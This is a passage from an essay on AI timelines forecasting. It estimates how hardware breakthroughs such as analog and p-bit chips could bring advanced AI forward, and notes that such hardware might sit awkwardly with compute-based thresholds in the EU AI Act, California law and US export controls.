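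The last row uses the same 25-fold improvement. If spending and software stalled, chips improving at 1.49× a year would need 8.1 years to match it. A stall would also give the new technology more time to arrive, so it would raise both the probability and the gain.

The sixteen-day estimate is for a single technology. Ten independent candidates with the same odds would add up to more than five months. But quantum computers, neuron cultures and embryo selection each have far lower odds on at least one premise, so the starting values are too high for most candidates.

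Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Estimating each one separately treats the premises as unrelated, but they tend to hold or fail together. For example, if AI becomes very good at materials research, a new chip is more likely to work well, to be manufacturable and to arrive early.

Suppose there is a 25% chance of such a world, in which the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. In the other 75% of cases they are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The averages are still 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5. But the chance that all four hold is now

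0.25 × 0.23 + 0.75 × 0.0064 = 0.062,

and the expected shift is 46 days, nearly three times as long. (The same link can work against the technology, because AI that good at research might itself count as advanced AI.)

Even a 46-day shift is small compared with how much forecasts move for other reasons. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved about a year and a half earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, after three months of new evidence. That is more than 30 times the 16-day shift. A forecaster with limited time would learn more by checking the pace of software progress than by following quantum computing.

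### Why unlikely breakthroughs are still worth watching

The effect is much larger than the 16-day average in worlds where AI arrives late. Halstead's 20% chance that the automated coder comes after January 2035 can serve as a rough estimate of the chance that advanced AI arrives late. If progress has stalled in those worlds, the last row of the table applies, and a single technology brings advanced AI forward by four months on average. Weighted by the 20% chance, that contributes 24 days to the overall average, more than the original estimate of 16. New hardware should therefore hardly change the median of a forecast with short timelines, but it should make the late tail somewhat thinner. People planning for the 2040s have more reason to follow new hardware than people planning for 2028.

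A breakthrough could also matter after advanced AI exists. Suppose that AI researchers already do most research in 2032, and in 2034 a new chip multiplies the available computing power tenfold. The chip would not change when advanced AI arrived, but a company could run ten times as many AI researchers. 80,000 Hours adds that more computing power also makes models smarter, because companies use it to train them as well as to run copies. Progress could then speed up abruptly, leaving little time to respond. The AI Futures Project's model allows for AI taking five years or more to get from automated coding to outperforming top experts. Halstead thinks that including automated hardware research in the model would make such a slow transition quite unlikely.

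A sudden surplus is more likely to come from a design that existing factories can make than from a technology that needs its own factory process. For example, a flash-based analog chip could create one if someone finds a way to run large models on it.

Some laws also set thresholds by counting the operations that today's chips perform. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's law on frontier AI uses a threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Both would still work for a processor with two-dimensional transistors, which would do the same digital arithmetic. But an analog array multiplies by passing a current through a device, and a p-bit takes random samples. It isn't clear how many operations a regulator should count for either, so a company could train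 a powerful model on such hardware without clearly crossing a threshold.

US export controls have a similar weakness, because they rate a chip partly by multiplying its operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it uses, and an analog chip has no fixed bit length. The flash-based chip from IBM and Micron made errors equivalent to using 3-bit weights, but a different circuit or a noisier batch would give a different figure.

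More efficient hardware would also make large training runs harder to notice. A data center that draws a gigawatt is hard to hide because it needs its own substations and cooling plant. Chips that did a hundred times as much computation per watt could do the same work with 10 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary industrial site uses.

Regulators can change these rules, and the European Commission can amend its threshold. New materials are unlikely to affect AI timelines because they take so long to reach the market. Governments would also have years of warning, since test wafers, design software and factory orders all come before the first products. They would have much less warning of designs that use existing factories, perhaps two years, so those designs need closer attention even though they get less press than quantum computers.
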